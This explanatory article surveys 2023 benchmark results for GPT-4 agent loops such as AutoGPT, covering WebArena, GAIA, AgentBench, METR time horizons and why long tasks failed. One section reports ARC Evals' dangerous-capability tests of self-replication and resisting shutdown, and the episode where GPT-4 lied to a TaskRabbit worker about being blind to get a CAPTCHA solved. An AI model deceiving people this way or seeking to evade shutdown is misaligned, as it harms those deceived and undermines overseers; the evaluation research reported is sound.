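The first tests of GPT-4 in a loop came before AutoGPT, and several research groups published larger tests during 2023. GPT-4 agents usually outperformed agents built on other models of the time, and they completed many tasks that needed only a few steps. On realistic tasks, they failed far more often than people did. Each group wrote its own scaffold or adapted an existing one, so each score measures a particular combination of model, prompt and tools.

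### Making money and copying itself

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the team's test in its system card, which covers the model's risks. ARC Evals put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in text and delegate work to copies of itself. The team wanted to know whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account for calling a language model, could without human help earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. In a preliminary assessment, the team found GPT-4 ineffective at this.

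The system card also describes the best-known episode from the test. GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, and told the worker it had a vision impairment. The episode shows that the model could produce a plausible lie when a task called for one, but it is poor evidence of autonomy because a researcher operated the website for the model.

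AutoGPT's enthusiasts had some reason to set aside the finding that GPT-4 was ineffective. ARC Evals had tested an earlier version with a shorter context window and could not fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task).

Later that year, the team published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), in which they gave twelve tasks to four agents. The simplest agent combined the released GPT-4 with a scaffold that let it write out its reasoning and run commands on a computer. The second used the same model and could also browse the web and hand subtasks to helpers. The other two used much the same scaffold as the second, one with the early GPT-4 and one with Anthropic's Claude. People watched the runs, intercepted potentially harmful actions and changed the model's text when it refused a task, but otherwise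 gave almost no help.

At least one agent completed each of four tasks:

- finding a password in a computer's files
- making a phone call through an online service
- listing the BBC's most-read news articles
- looking up a vote count on Wikipedia

No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture, finding a company's new employees, and setting up another language model on a rented server. Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three earned partial credit. The delegating agent succeeded four times with the released GPT-4 and only once with the early version. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's additional training may explain the difference. But the released model also had a context window of about 32,000 tokens, several times that of the early version, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

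In the longest run they describe, a GPT-4 agent carried out many steps competently but failed to achieve its goal, which was to obtain a particular student's university password with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part. The agent, which delegated work to helpers, took more than a hundred actions across over a dozen subtasks. But it left the student's university out of its instructions to one helper, which then researched a different person with the same name. The agent used that research to write a personalised email, made an unconvincing copy of the login page, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a website.

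The paper has no human baseline, so it is hard to say how difficult the tasks would be for a person. It describes all twelve as easier than surviving and spreading in the real world, and concludes that the agents were far from being able to do that. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a similar result for a newer model, GPT-4o, which completed some of the steps in a set of replication tasks but scored 0% over 100 trials.

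### Errands on the web

AutoGPT's users mostly wanted help with ordinary work, much of it on websites. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on this kind of work safely, using working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing program code and a system for running an online store. It also provides a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. Some of its 812 tasks are lookups, such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo. In one of the harder examples, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map, and write the route into a file in a code project. For tasks that change something, a program checks whether the websites end up in the right state, so an agent gets no credit for only saying it has finished.

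The scaffold was simple. At each step the model received the task, its previous action and a text version of the current page with every button and link numbered. The prompt also explained the rules and gave two examples. The model then wrote its reasoning and chose one action, such as clicking a numbered button or typing into a box.

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students tried one task from each of 170 groups of similar tasks. They completed 78.24% and took an average of 110 seconds per task. About half of their failures came from misreading the task or leaving out part of the answer, so a perfect score would be hard for anyone, but the agent still scored far below the students.

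One instruction noticeably affected GPT-4's score. The original prompt told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible, as a few were. With that instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70% overall. Removing the instruction raised the score to 14.41%, or from about 95 tasks to 117, but made GPT-4 worse at recognising the impossible ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, quotes an earlier published figure of 10.59%.

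Prompting the model to reason before acting, known as chain-of-thought prompting, raised GPT-3.5's score only from 6.41% to 8.75%, a much smaller gain than on mathematical word problems. GPT-4 was also inconsistent, completing every task in only four of 61 groups of similar tasks. An agent that could copy one named code project into the user's account might fail to copy all of a company's projects, which requires repeating the same operation many times.

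*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) used the live internet instead of copied websites. It consists of 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer, each with one short correct answer. An easy question is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a government website. In one of the hardest, the agent has to identify an astronaut in a NASA photograph, find the group he trained with, and work out which member spent the least time in space.

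The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions require at most about five steps and one tool, Level 2 questions require roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions may require any number of steps and tools. The annotators who checked the questions, most of whom had a university degree, answered 92% correctly overall, taking about 6 minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the most complex.

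GPT-4 with plugins, which connected ChatGPT to services such as web search, answered 15% of GAIA's questions correctly. It got no more than 30% at Level 1 and none at Level 3. These scores somewhat overstate its autonomy, because ChatGPT could not then choose its own plugins, so the researchers selected the ones that seemed most useful for each question. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists a score of 64.8% on GAIA's public questions for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.

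### AutoGPT on the same questions

Mialon and colleagues also ran AutoGPT, with GPT-4 choosing the commands. This was close to an ideal test of the hopes from April, because AutoGPT had been in development for seven months, one of the paper's authors worked on the project, and the questions required the kind of web research that its users had praised most.

AutoGPT did badly. Mialon and colleagues call its results disappointing at Level 2, and even at Level 1 when compared with GPT-4 without any tools. It was also slow. A later paper on a different agent, *Eliza* (2025), gives scores that put AutoGPT in a slightly better light:

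| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.68% | 1.89% | 0% | 4% |
| AutoGPT | 15.05% | 0.63% | 0% | 5% |

The two accounts are hard to reconcile at Level 1, where the later table has AutoGPT ahead. Both show that it got almost nothing right when a question needed more than about five steps. Overall, the loop and its tools added perhaps one percentage point to GPT-4's score, whereas letting a person pick the plugins raised it to 15%. Mialon and colleagues thought AutoGPT's prompt or its GPT-4 API settings might explain the poor result, and said it needed new tests.

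This fits the first users' impression that GPT-4 did better when a person steered it, although GAIA's researchers only chose the plugins and then let GPT-4 answer on its own.

*AutoGen* (2023), a paper that introduced a framework for building agents out of several conversing models, reports that it was difficult to make AutoGPT follow the rules of MiniWoB++, a collection of small web-page exercises. This is minor evidence, because the paper presents a rival to AutoGPT and gives no score for AutoGPT on the exercises.

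### Where AutoGPT beat its rivals

AutoGPT's most favourable results came early. In June, *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) adapted it to two simulated environments. One was WebShop, an imitation online store with more than a million real products. The agent receives a request, such as one for a faux-leather folding storage box of a certain size and below a certain price, and succeeds only if it buys a product that matches on every point. The other was AlfWorld, the text-based household that Shinn and colleagues had used for Reflexion. AutoGPT received the request as its goal and the possible actions as its commands, with one to three examples of how to use them.

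Yang and colleagues compared it with imitation-learning models, which are smaller models that other researchers had trained on human or expert demonstrations of these same tasks. AutoGPT had no such training. Its success rates were:

| | WebShop | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| Best imitation-learning model | 22.7% | 30.6% |

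The AlfWorld result is the stronger of the two. AutoGPT with GPT-4 completed 65 of 134 games with a limit of 35 steps per game. The trained model completed 41, even with a limit of 50. A general model given a few examples had beaten one trained for the task, as people in April had some reason to expect. Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had shown its potential for practical use.

GPT-4's lead over the trained model in WebShop was too small to mean much. Yang and colleagues used only the first 50 requests because GPT-4 was expensive, and they ran AutoGPT once. GPT-4's score of 24% is 12 correct purchases, and the trained model averaged between 11 and 12. GPT-4 bought something in only 68% of cases, while the trained model always did. Buying less often gave GPT-4 a lower score on a measure that awards partial credit for near misses, but a shopper might prefer it, since 35% of GPT-4's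 purchases were correct.

Yang and colleagues did not compare AutoGPT with people, but WebShop's creators had tested human experts on a larger set of requests in 2022 and found that they succeeded 59% of the time. By that standard, AutoGPT's 24% was poor for a shopping assistant, though it was good for an agent that had not been trained for the task.

The table also shows that AutoGPT's success depended heavily on its model. All three AutoGPT rows used the same scaffold, but GPT-4 succeeded more than six times as often as GPT-3.5 in AlfWorld. This gap matters because some of the April reports probably describe AutoGPT running on GPT-3.5.

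GPT-4 improved further when the trained model offered suggestions at each step. In WebShop, five suggestions raised its success rate to 32%, higher than either system achieved alone. GPT-4 could apparently recognise some good ideas it did not produce itself. But the suggestions could mislead GPT-3.5. In AlfWorld, where they were often repetitive, they reduced its success rate from 7.5% to 3%.

### Eight environments and a plainer loop

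Tests in one or two environments might overstate or understate GPT-4's ability. In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore tested 27 language models in eight environments, including WebShop and AlfWorld. They deliberately used a very simple scaffold, a ReAct-style loop that ran until the task ended or the model ran out of turns. It had no vector memory, helpers or second attempts, and it dropped the oldest exchanges when the history grew beyond about 3,500 tokens.

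GPT-4 had the highest score in six of the eight environments. GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead of it in the other two:

| Environment | What the agent does | Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answers questions and changes settings by typing commands | Success rate | 42.4% | 32.6% |
| Database | Queries and edits tables | Success rate | 32.0% | 36.7% |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions from a huge store of linked facts | Overlap with the correct answer | 58.8% | 25.9% |
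| Card game | Plays against a simple program | Win rate | 74.5% | 33.7% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Reconstructs a strange story from yes-or-no answers | Share of the plot found | 16.6% | 10.5% |
| Household (AlfWorld) | Moves and uses objects in a described house | Success rate | 78.0% | 16.0% |
| Web shopping (WebShop) | Buys a product that fits a request | Match, with partial credit | 61.1% | 64.1% |
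| Web browsing | Chooses the next click or entry on recorded pages | Share of steps correct | 29.0% | 20.0% |

Liu and colleagues combined these into one score by dividing each result by the average of all 27 models and then averaging across environments. GPT-4 got 4.01, or about four times the average model's score. That average was low because many of the models were small open ones that failed almost everything, so GPT-4's score is less impressive than it sounds, and there is no human baseline to compare it with.

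Liu and colleagues thought GPT-4's 78% success rate on the household tasks showed practical usability in that setting, but they also wrote that even GPT-4 was not yet a practically usable agent. Both can be true, because 78% may be enough in a game, where failure does no harm. GPT-4 succeeded on 42% of the operating system tasks, so somebody has to check every result there, and a mistaken command may delete files.

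The household score also allows a rough comparison of scaffolds. GPT-4 completed 78% of AlfWorld tasks in the plain loop, but only 48.5% in AutoGPT's format. The two tests used different sets of tasks and examples, and perhaps different versions of GPT-4, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the scaffold. It is still evidence against the idea that AutoGPT's additional components helped. Reflexion had scored higher than either, but with repeated attempts at each task.

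### Three and a half minutes

These benchmarks use different scales, so it is hard to compare 14% in WebArena with 42% on operating system tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, introduced a common scale based on how long tasks take people. This scale measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

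To measure it, METR collects tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours of human work. Most involve software, and a program can score nearly all of them. METR pays people with relevant skills to do the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. For some tasks it estimates the time instead. It then gives an agent several attempts at each task.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results. Agents usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

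P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, P(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as t increases. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. The formula uses logarithms, so going from one minute to two has the same effect as going from one hour to two.

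*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, puts GPT-4's 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. The interval is wide because few of the tasks are short enough to measure a model as weak as GPT-4 precisely.

GPT-4 could still complete some longer tasks, and it failed at some shorter ones. With a horizon of 3.5 minutes and a β of 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration, GPT-4 would complete about 80% of tasks that take a person 42 seconds, 35% of seven-minute tasks and 8% of one-hour tasks. AutoGPT's demonstrations could therefore include real successes at long tasks, especially if people shared only the good runs, even though a user who gave the agent an hour's work would nearly always see it fail.

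METR's horizon does not carry over directly to other kinds of tasks. WebArena's errands took people 110 seconds on average, well below the 3.5-minute horizon, so by METR's curve, GPT-4 should have completed more than half of them, but it completed about one in seven. Working through web pages in text form was evidently much harder for GPT-4, relative to people, than the short software tasks METR mostly uses. Even so, both measurements put GPT-4's reliable range as an agent at minutes or less, while the people who hoped AutoGPT would run a business had been thinking of weeks.

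### The case that the scaffolds were too simple

A defender of the original expectation could reply that nobody had given GPT-4 a good enough scaffold, and the researchers often said something similar. Kinniment and colleagues said somebody could build agents like theirs with moderate effort from public techniques. They had found that the quality of the scaffold and prompts made a significant difference, and they warned that better scaffolds might improve quickly. Liu and colleagues chose a plain loop because it was cheap and common, and didn't claim it was the best available. In WebArena, a single sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4's score by almost a quarter, and Yang and colleagues found that AutoGPT performed poorly until they added examples of each command.

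The scores are therefore lower limits on what GPT-4 could do as an agent. They are better evidence of what a typical user could expect in 2023, since that user also had a simple scaffold, often a worse one. Later developers got considerably better results from GPT-4 on some programming tasks.

But the tests were also easier in several ways than the work people had in mind. Most tasks were short and had a clear goal that a program or a person could check. In GAIA, researchers selected the plugins, and ARC Evals overrode refusals that would have ended a run. None of these benchmarks measured a full week of work, but an agent that usually fails at ten-minute tasks is unlikely to complete a week's work.

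### Minecraft and the chemistry laboratory

The best evidence that a careful scaffold could keep GPT-4 working for a long time came from Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and turn them into increasingly advanced tools. In *Voyager* (2023), Guanzhi Wang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA and several universities had GPT-4 play the game by writing short programs that controlled a character through ready-made functions. GPT-4 received a text description of the character's surroundings and possessions instead of seeing the screen.

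Voyager's loop had three main parts. First, GPT-4 proposed the next task based on what the character already had and could do. Second, it wrote a program for that task, ran it, read any error messages and revised the program, for up to a few rounds. A separate GPT-4 call then checked the character's state, including its inventory, to judge whether the task was complete. Third, the scaffold saved each successful program in a library so that GPT-4 could reuse it in later programs. This is close to what Mowshowitz had hoped for, building large tasks out of small ones, and it worked because a saved program does the same thing each time it runs.

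The researchers adapted AutoGPT to the same game, also with GPT-4, and ran each system three times. Voyager took 6 cycles on average to make its first wooden tool, and AutoGPT took 92. For iron tools, Voyager took 21 and AutoGPT 135. Voyager made diamond tools in one of its three runs, and AutoGPT never did. Within 160 cycles Voyager discovered 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best of the other methods. When the researchers removed the separate check on whether a task was complete, Voyager discovered 73% fewer items.

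Two chemistry projects had impressive results of another kind. In *ChemCrow* (2023), Andres Bran, Sam Cox and colleagues gave GPT-4 expert-designed tools (18 in the published version) for jobs such as looking up molecules, planning syntheses and checking for hazards. GPT-4 planned syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts, which IBM's robotic laboratory carried out. Before each run, the laboratory's software reported any problems with the procedure, such as too little solvent, and the agent revised it until the software accepted it.

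*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023) describes Coscientist, a similar system built by Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight, Ben Kline and Gabe Gomes at Carnegie Mellon University. GPT-4 could search the web, run code, read technical manuals and send instructions to laboratory equipment. Given a goal and a set of available chemicals, it planned reactions of two well-known kinds that join carbon atoms, and wrote the code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. At one point it used the wrong command for a heating device, then consulted the manual and corrected the code. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had produced the intended substances. People still had to move the sample plates between machines.

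All three systems worked in a narrow domain, with tools that specialists had built or chosen for it. A function for mining a block or a program for planning a chemical synthesis does its one job far more reliably than GPT-4 could by reasoning in text. Feedback was also quick and specific. Minecraft showed at once whether the character had an iron pickaxe, and the laboratory software rejected a faulty procedure before anyone wasted chemicals on it. By contrast, AutoGPT's users often gave it goals that had no such check.

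These conditions were not enough by themselves, since WebArena also offered working websites and a fixed set of actions, and GPT-4 still failed six out of seven tasks. The chemistry papers mainly present selected examples, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from them to compare with WebArena's. Voyager chose its own tasks, an advantage that few users could give an agent at work. It moved on from a task after several failed attempts, and if its character died, it came back to life with all its possessions.

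## What stopped the loops from finishing long tasks?

GPT-4 rarely failed at a single small step. The revised version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the original GPT-4 had a 98% success rate on 66 tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Its success rate was 23% on 97 tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and zero on seven research tasks of eight hours each. The longer tasks were also harder, but people had expected AutoGPT's loop to overcome this by breaking a hard task into many easy steps.

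Explanations of the failure changed as models improved. By June 2023, observers of the new agents commonly listed three limitations. Short context windows left too little room for history and instructions. Models planned badly over many steps and struggled to adjust a plan after an unexpected error. They also made mistakes in the text they used to control their tools. Herd looked back in late 2024, after the release of OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. He did not mention memory, and attributed the slow progress mainly to two problems: models were weak at step-by-step thinking without special training, and agents had trouble reading web pages without vision.

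### Small errors multiply

The earlier calculation for a task with ten subtasks applies to any number of steps. If an agent gets each of n steps right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability

P = p^n.

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right has a 7.7% chance of completing fifty steps, because 0.95^50 ≈ 0.077. At 99% per step, the chance is 60.5%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps an agent can complete at a given success rate s:

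n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s set to 50%, small differences in p have large effects:

| Success per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 |

A person who asks ChatGPT one question at a time can hardly tell 99% accuracy from 99.9%, but an agent with the higher accuracy can work ten times as long before making a mistake. This may partly explain why GPT-4 impressed people much more in conversation than in a loop.

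Repairing errors helps as much as avoiding them, apart from the extra time that repairs take. If an agent with p = 0.95 notices and repairs 80% of its errors, only 1% of its steps leave an unrepaired error. Its chance of completing fifty steps then rises from 7.7% to 60.5%, the same as for an agent with p = 0.99.

This arithmetic can account for almost any failure at a long task, so it is a weak explanation on its own. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 got steps wrong or why it repaired so few of its errors.

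### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely divide into steps that anyone can count. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore used minutes of human work instead. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means the amount of work a person does in that time. The success rate then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance:

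P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t and h mean the same as in METR's formula, and the time horizon h becomes the agent's half-life. GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes, so it would complete a seven-minute task (two half-lives) 25% of the time and a 35-minute task (ten half-lives) about 0.1% of the time. For 99% reliability, a task can last only about one-seventieth of the half-life, which is three seconds for GPT-4.

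Under the formula, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord found that the formula's curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes.

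However, the two curves give very different success rates for long tasks. With the illustrative slope of 0.6 used earlier, METR's curve gives GPT-4 a 12% chance of completing a 35-minute task, more than a hundred times Ord's figure.

### Is the chance of failure really constant?

Both p^n and the half-life formula assume that each part of a task is as risky as the last and that its outcome doesn't depend on earlier ones. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026 after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had added a second parameter, k, which lets the risk change during a task:

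P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life formula. When k is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, GPT-4's chance of completing a 35-minute task is about 6%.

A falling curve of this kind can appear even if an agent's risk of failure never changes within any task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of human work, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks, so the half-life formula predicts that it will complete 25% of two-hour tasks. It actually completes 41%, the average of 81% and 1%. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

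Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve cannot be used to separate the two explanations, and tries to separate them with repeated runs of the same tasks. If an agent completes some tasks every time and others never, the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty, and Zhao can allow for this. The repeated runs gave no sign that the risk falls within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data (GPT-4 was not among them), they suggested that it rises. But this depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao also notes that a task's difficulty for an agent may simply grow faster than the time a person needs.

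The dispute matters most for predictions about very reliable or very long work. It matters little for AutoGPT, because all three curves put GPT-4's chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour below 10%.

### Repeating the same mistake

The repair rate is where GPT-4 did especially badly. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and assigned each a main reason for the failure:

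| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up early or submitted an unchecked answer | 8 | 16 |
| Calculated or reasoned incorrectly | 6 | 7 |
| Made a poor plan or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

In one run, GPT-4 Turbo, a slightly later version of GPT-4, put a backslash in the wrong place in a Python file. It tried many times to fix the error and then gave up.

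Differences in task difficulty and scaffolding complicate the comparison with o1. o1 completed more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. METR also ran o1 in a different scaffold, which had the model propose six possible actions at each step and score them before choosing one. That scaffold alone could have prevented some repetition.

AutoGPT had no such safeguard. A stuck model could also waste money by repeatedly choosing "Do nothing", a valid command, because each choice led to another paid call.

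Other developers tried to prevent repetition from outside the model. AgentGPT, a program much like AutoGPT, used vector search to filter out repetitive tasks, according to the release notes for its *v.0.7.0-beta*. This could catch a task that the model had reworded, which Reflexion's rule against identical actions could not. But similarity in meaning is an imperfect test, because an agent sometimes should repeat a search, for example after a website has been down.

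### Could GPT-4 correct its own reasoning?

AutoGPT's prompt told the model to criticise itself constantly, so its success depended partly on whether GPT-4's criticism was any good. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this directly. They asked GPT-4 a question, asked it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review in the prompt. In the main experiment the model had no outside information. In another, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched. GPT-4 scored as follows:

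| | GSM8K (word problems) | CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | HotpotQA (facts from several articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| After one review | 91.5% | 79.5% | 49.0% |
| After two reviews | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |
| With the correct answer as a check | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |

GPT-4 did worse when it reviewed its own work. The samples were small (200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotpotQA), so the drop on GSM8K was 13 questions. But Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in three other models on the first two sets, and two other review prompts did not help GPT-4 Turbo either. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. Checking against the correct answer helped because it stopped the model from changing answers that were already right. They attributed Reflexion's gains to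 the same kind of check.

The drop would compound in a loop. If each of ten steps had the success rate of GPT-4's first answers on GSM8K, all ten would succeed 63% of the time. With its success rate after two reviews, that would fall to 31%. Agent steps are not word problems, so these figures only illustrate how much bad reviews can lower the chance of finishing a task.

The main difficulty seems to have been finding the mistake. According to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), models could correct an error when told where it was. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes related research in which the best models could not reliably find mistakes even in the simplest, most unambiguous cases.

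Error messages help to explain why GPT-4 worked relatively well with code and laboratory software. They show that something is wrong and often where. But many mistakes produce no error message. When the GPT-4 agent in the ARC Evals test researched the wrong person, the web pages loaded normally and the agent carried on.

A second model call could check the work, as in Voyager, but this did not always help. A language model rated the answers of ChemCrow, the chemistry agent, about equal to those of plain GPT-4, while expert chemists thought ChemCrow's were much better. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate GSM8K math problems. The debate used nine answers per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine separate answers.

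### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An uncorrected mistake may also make the next step more likely to fail. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, the chance would have been 86%.

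The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had chosen. Even when all of these were correct, the model was less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long prompts cause some errors by themselves. Accuracy fell further when the researchers included more wrong answers. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reasoned at length before answering.

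None of these models was GPT-4, and adding numbers is very different from researching a market. But AutoGPT's prompts met the conditions for the effect, because they contained the model's own past replies, including the bad ones, sometimes twice. The effect might also explain some of the repetition, since another failed attempt is quite a likely continuation after a page of them.

### Short memory

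Users could easily see their agents forgetting things. According to AgentGPT's documentation, agents tended to forget their earlier actions after a few loops because they had room for only about 8,000 tokens. The usual remedy was vector memory, which a developer had proposed for AutoGPT in *Pinecone Vectorized Memory*.

But a vector search finds similar passages, which are not always the ones an agent needs. Suppose MuseumGPT, the invented agent from earlier, has found the opening hours of two museums and must detect that the third museum's hours are missing. A search for opening hours returns the two results it already has. No stored passage records that the third is missing, so no search can find that fact, though a checklist would show it.

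AutoGPT soon stopped supporting these databases. A note added on 5 June 2023 to *Giving Auto-GPT Long-Term Memory with Weaviate* (Shorten and Hwang, 2023), a tutorial from the company behind Weaviate, describes the removal of external vector stores as temporary, while AutoGPT's developers reorganised the code. AutoGPT's documentation confirms that the project removed Pinecone, Milvus, Redis and Weaviate because they were incompatible with work on the memory system, and leaves open whether support will return. The developers therefore removed the databases for engineering reasons, not because tests had shown them to be useless. Their willingness to do without them still suggests that the databases were not essential to what AutoGPT could do at the time.

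Short memory cannot be the main explanation for GPT-4's failures. AutoGPT got almost nothing right on GAIA questions that needed five to ten steps, and a run that short does not need a large archive. Memory would have mattered more if the agents had been able to keep working through longer runs. The version of GPT-4 whose failures METR classified had a context window of 128,000 tokens, about sixteen times the standard size in April 2023, and its most common failure was still repeating actions that had already failed.

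### Web pages and broken commands

In April 2023, programmers could send GPT-4 only text. To show it a web page, a scaffold had to extract the words or pass on some of the HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display the page. Herd had expected language models to read HTML well, but he wrote that pages were reportedly not written in very clear HTML, and developers spent a lot of time working around the failures. By late 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were building agents that looked at images of the screen instead.

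This could explain part of GPT-4's poor score on WebArena's short errands, but it cannot explain its short time horizon on METR's tasks. None of METR's tasks required a mouse, and agents worked mainly by running Python code and typed commands, which are already text.

Agents also had to act on the pages they could see. Developers could add tools for particular jobs, such as posting tweets or paying at an online shop, but people do too many different things on the internet for developers to build a tool for each. Sequoia Capital argued that agents would eventually have to write their own code for unfamiliar situations, and that doing this reliably required "a step function improvement in models".

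Malformed commands, which AutoGPT's repair routines had to catch, were a more basic problem. GPT-3 had been much worse than GPT-4 at formatting commands. In one of METR's tests, it kept using the wrong format even after the scaffold had explained the right one. With GPT-4, malformed commands were mostly a nuisance, and METR did not need a separate category for them when it classified the model's failures.

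A command can also be valid but a poor choice. METR saw GPT-4o, a newer model, write a script to a file using a separate command for each line, which a format check would not catch.

### Cost and delay

GPT-4 was expensive for hobbyists, but its price does not explain why the loops failed to finish long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR compared the cost of successful agent runs with the pay of a software engineer earning $143.61 an hour. More than 80% of these runs cost less than a tenth of what the engineer would have been paid for the same task. That figure covers all the models METR tested, most of which were newer than GPT-4. But even at GPT-4's launch prices, a fifty-step AutoGPT run cost $10.50, about four and a half minutes of the engineer's pay. Companies would have paid that for an hour of reliable work.

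Cost did rule out one crude solution, rerunning the agent until it succeeded. An agent with a 7.7% chance of success needs 13 attempts on average. At $10.50 each, those attempts cost about $137, nearly an hour of the engineer's pay. Unless a program could check the results, somebody would also have to find the one good result among a dozen bad ones.

Delay mattered even less. At two steps a minute, fifty steps take 25 minutes, which is tedious for a person watching the screen but not a problem for a program running overnight. Slow, expensive calls probably did more harm to research, because they discouraged people from testing each change to a scaffold on hundreds of tasks. Yang and colleagues, for instance, tried GPT-4 on only 50 shopping requests because of the expense.

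### Training for conversation

GPT-4 was trained to predict text and give helpful answers, which gave it little practice at long tasks, where it might have to take fifty actions, detect at the thirtieth that the plan had failed, and start again from the twentieth. Most text does not record this process in detail, and in a chat the user usually notices the problem first.

Some of the habits METR observed fit this explanation. Agents often assumed they already knew how to do a task and looked for information only after something had gone wrong. In one task, the instructions mentioned a manual for unfamiliar software. Even the agents that succeeded usually began by guessing its commands and opened the manual only after an error. In another task, the agents had to open a file in an unknown text encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the simple command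 that identifies it. A quick, confident guess is often good enough in a conversation, where correcting it takes one sentence.

Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models on the outcomes of whole tasks. A model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. The model can learn to check its work or change its approach without anyone writing an example. METR suggested that such training could explain why time horizons seemed to grow faster from 2024, but warned that this might be a one-time gain.

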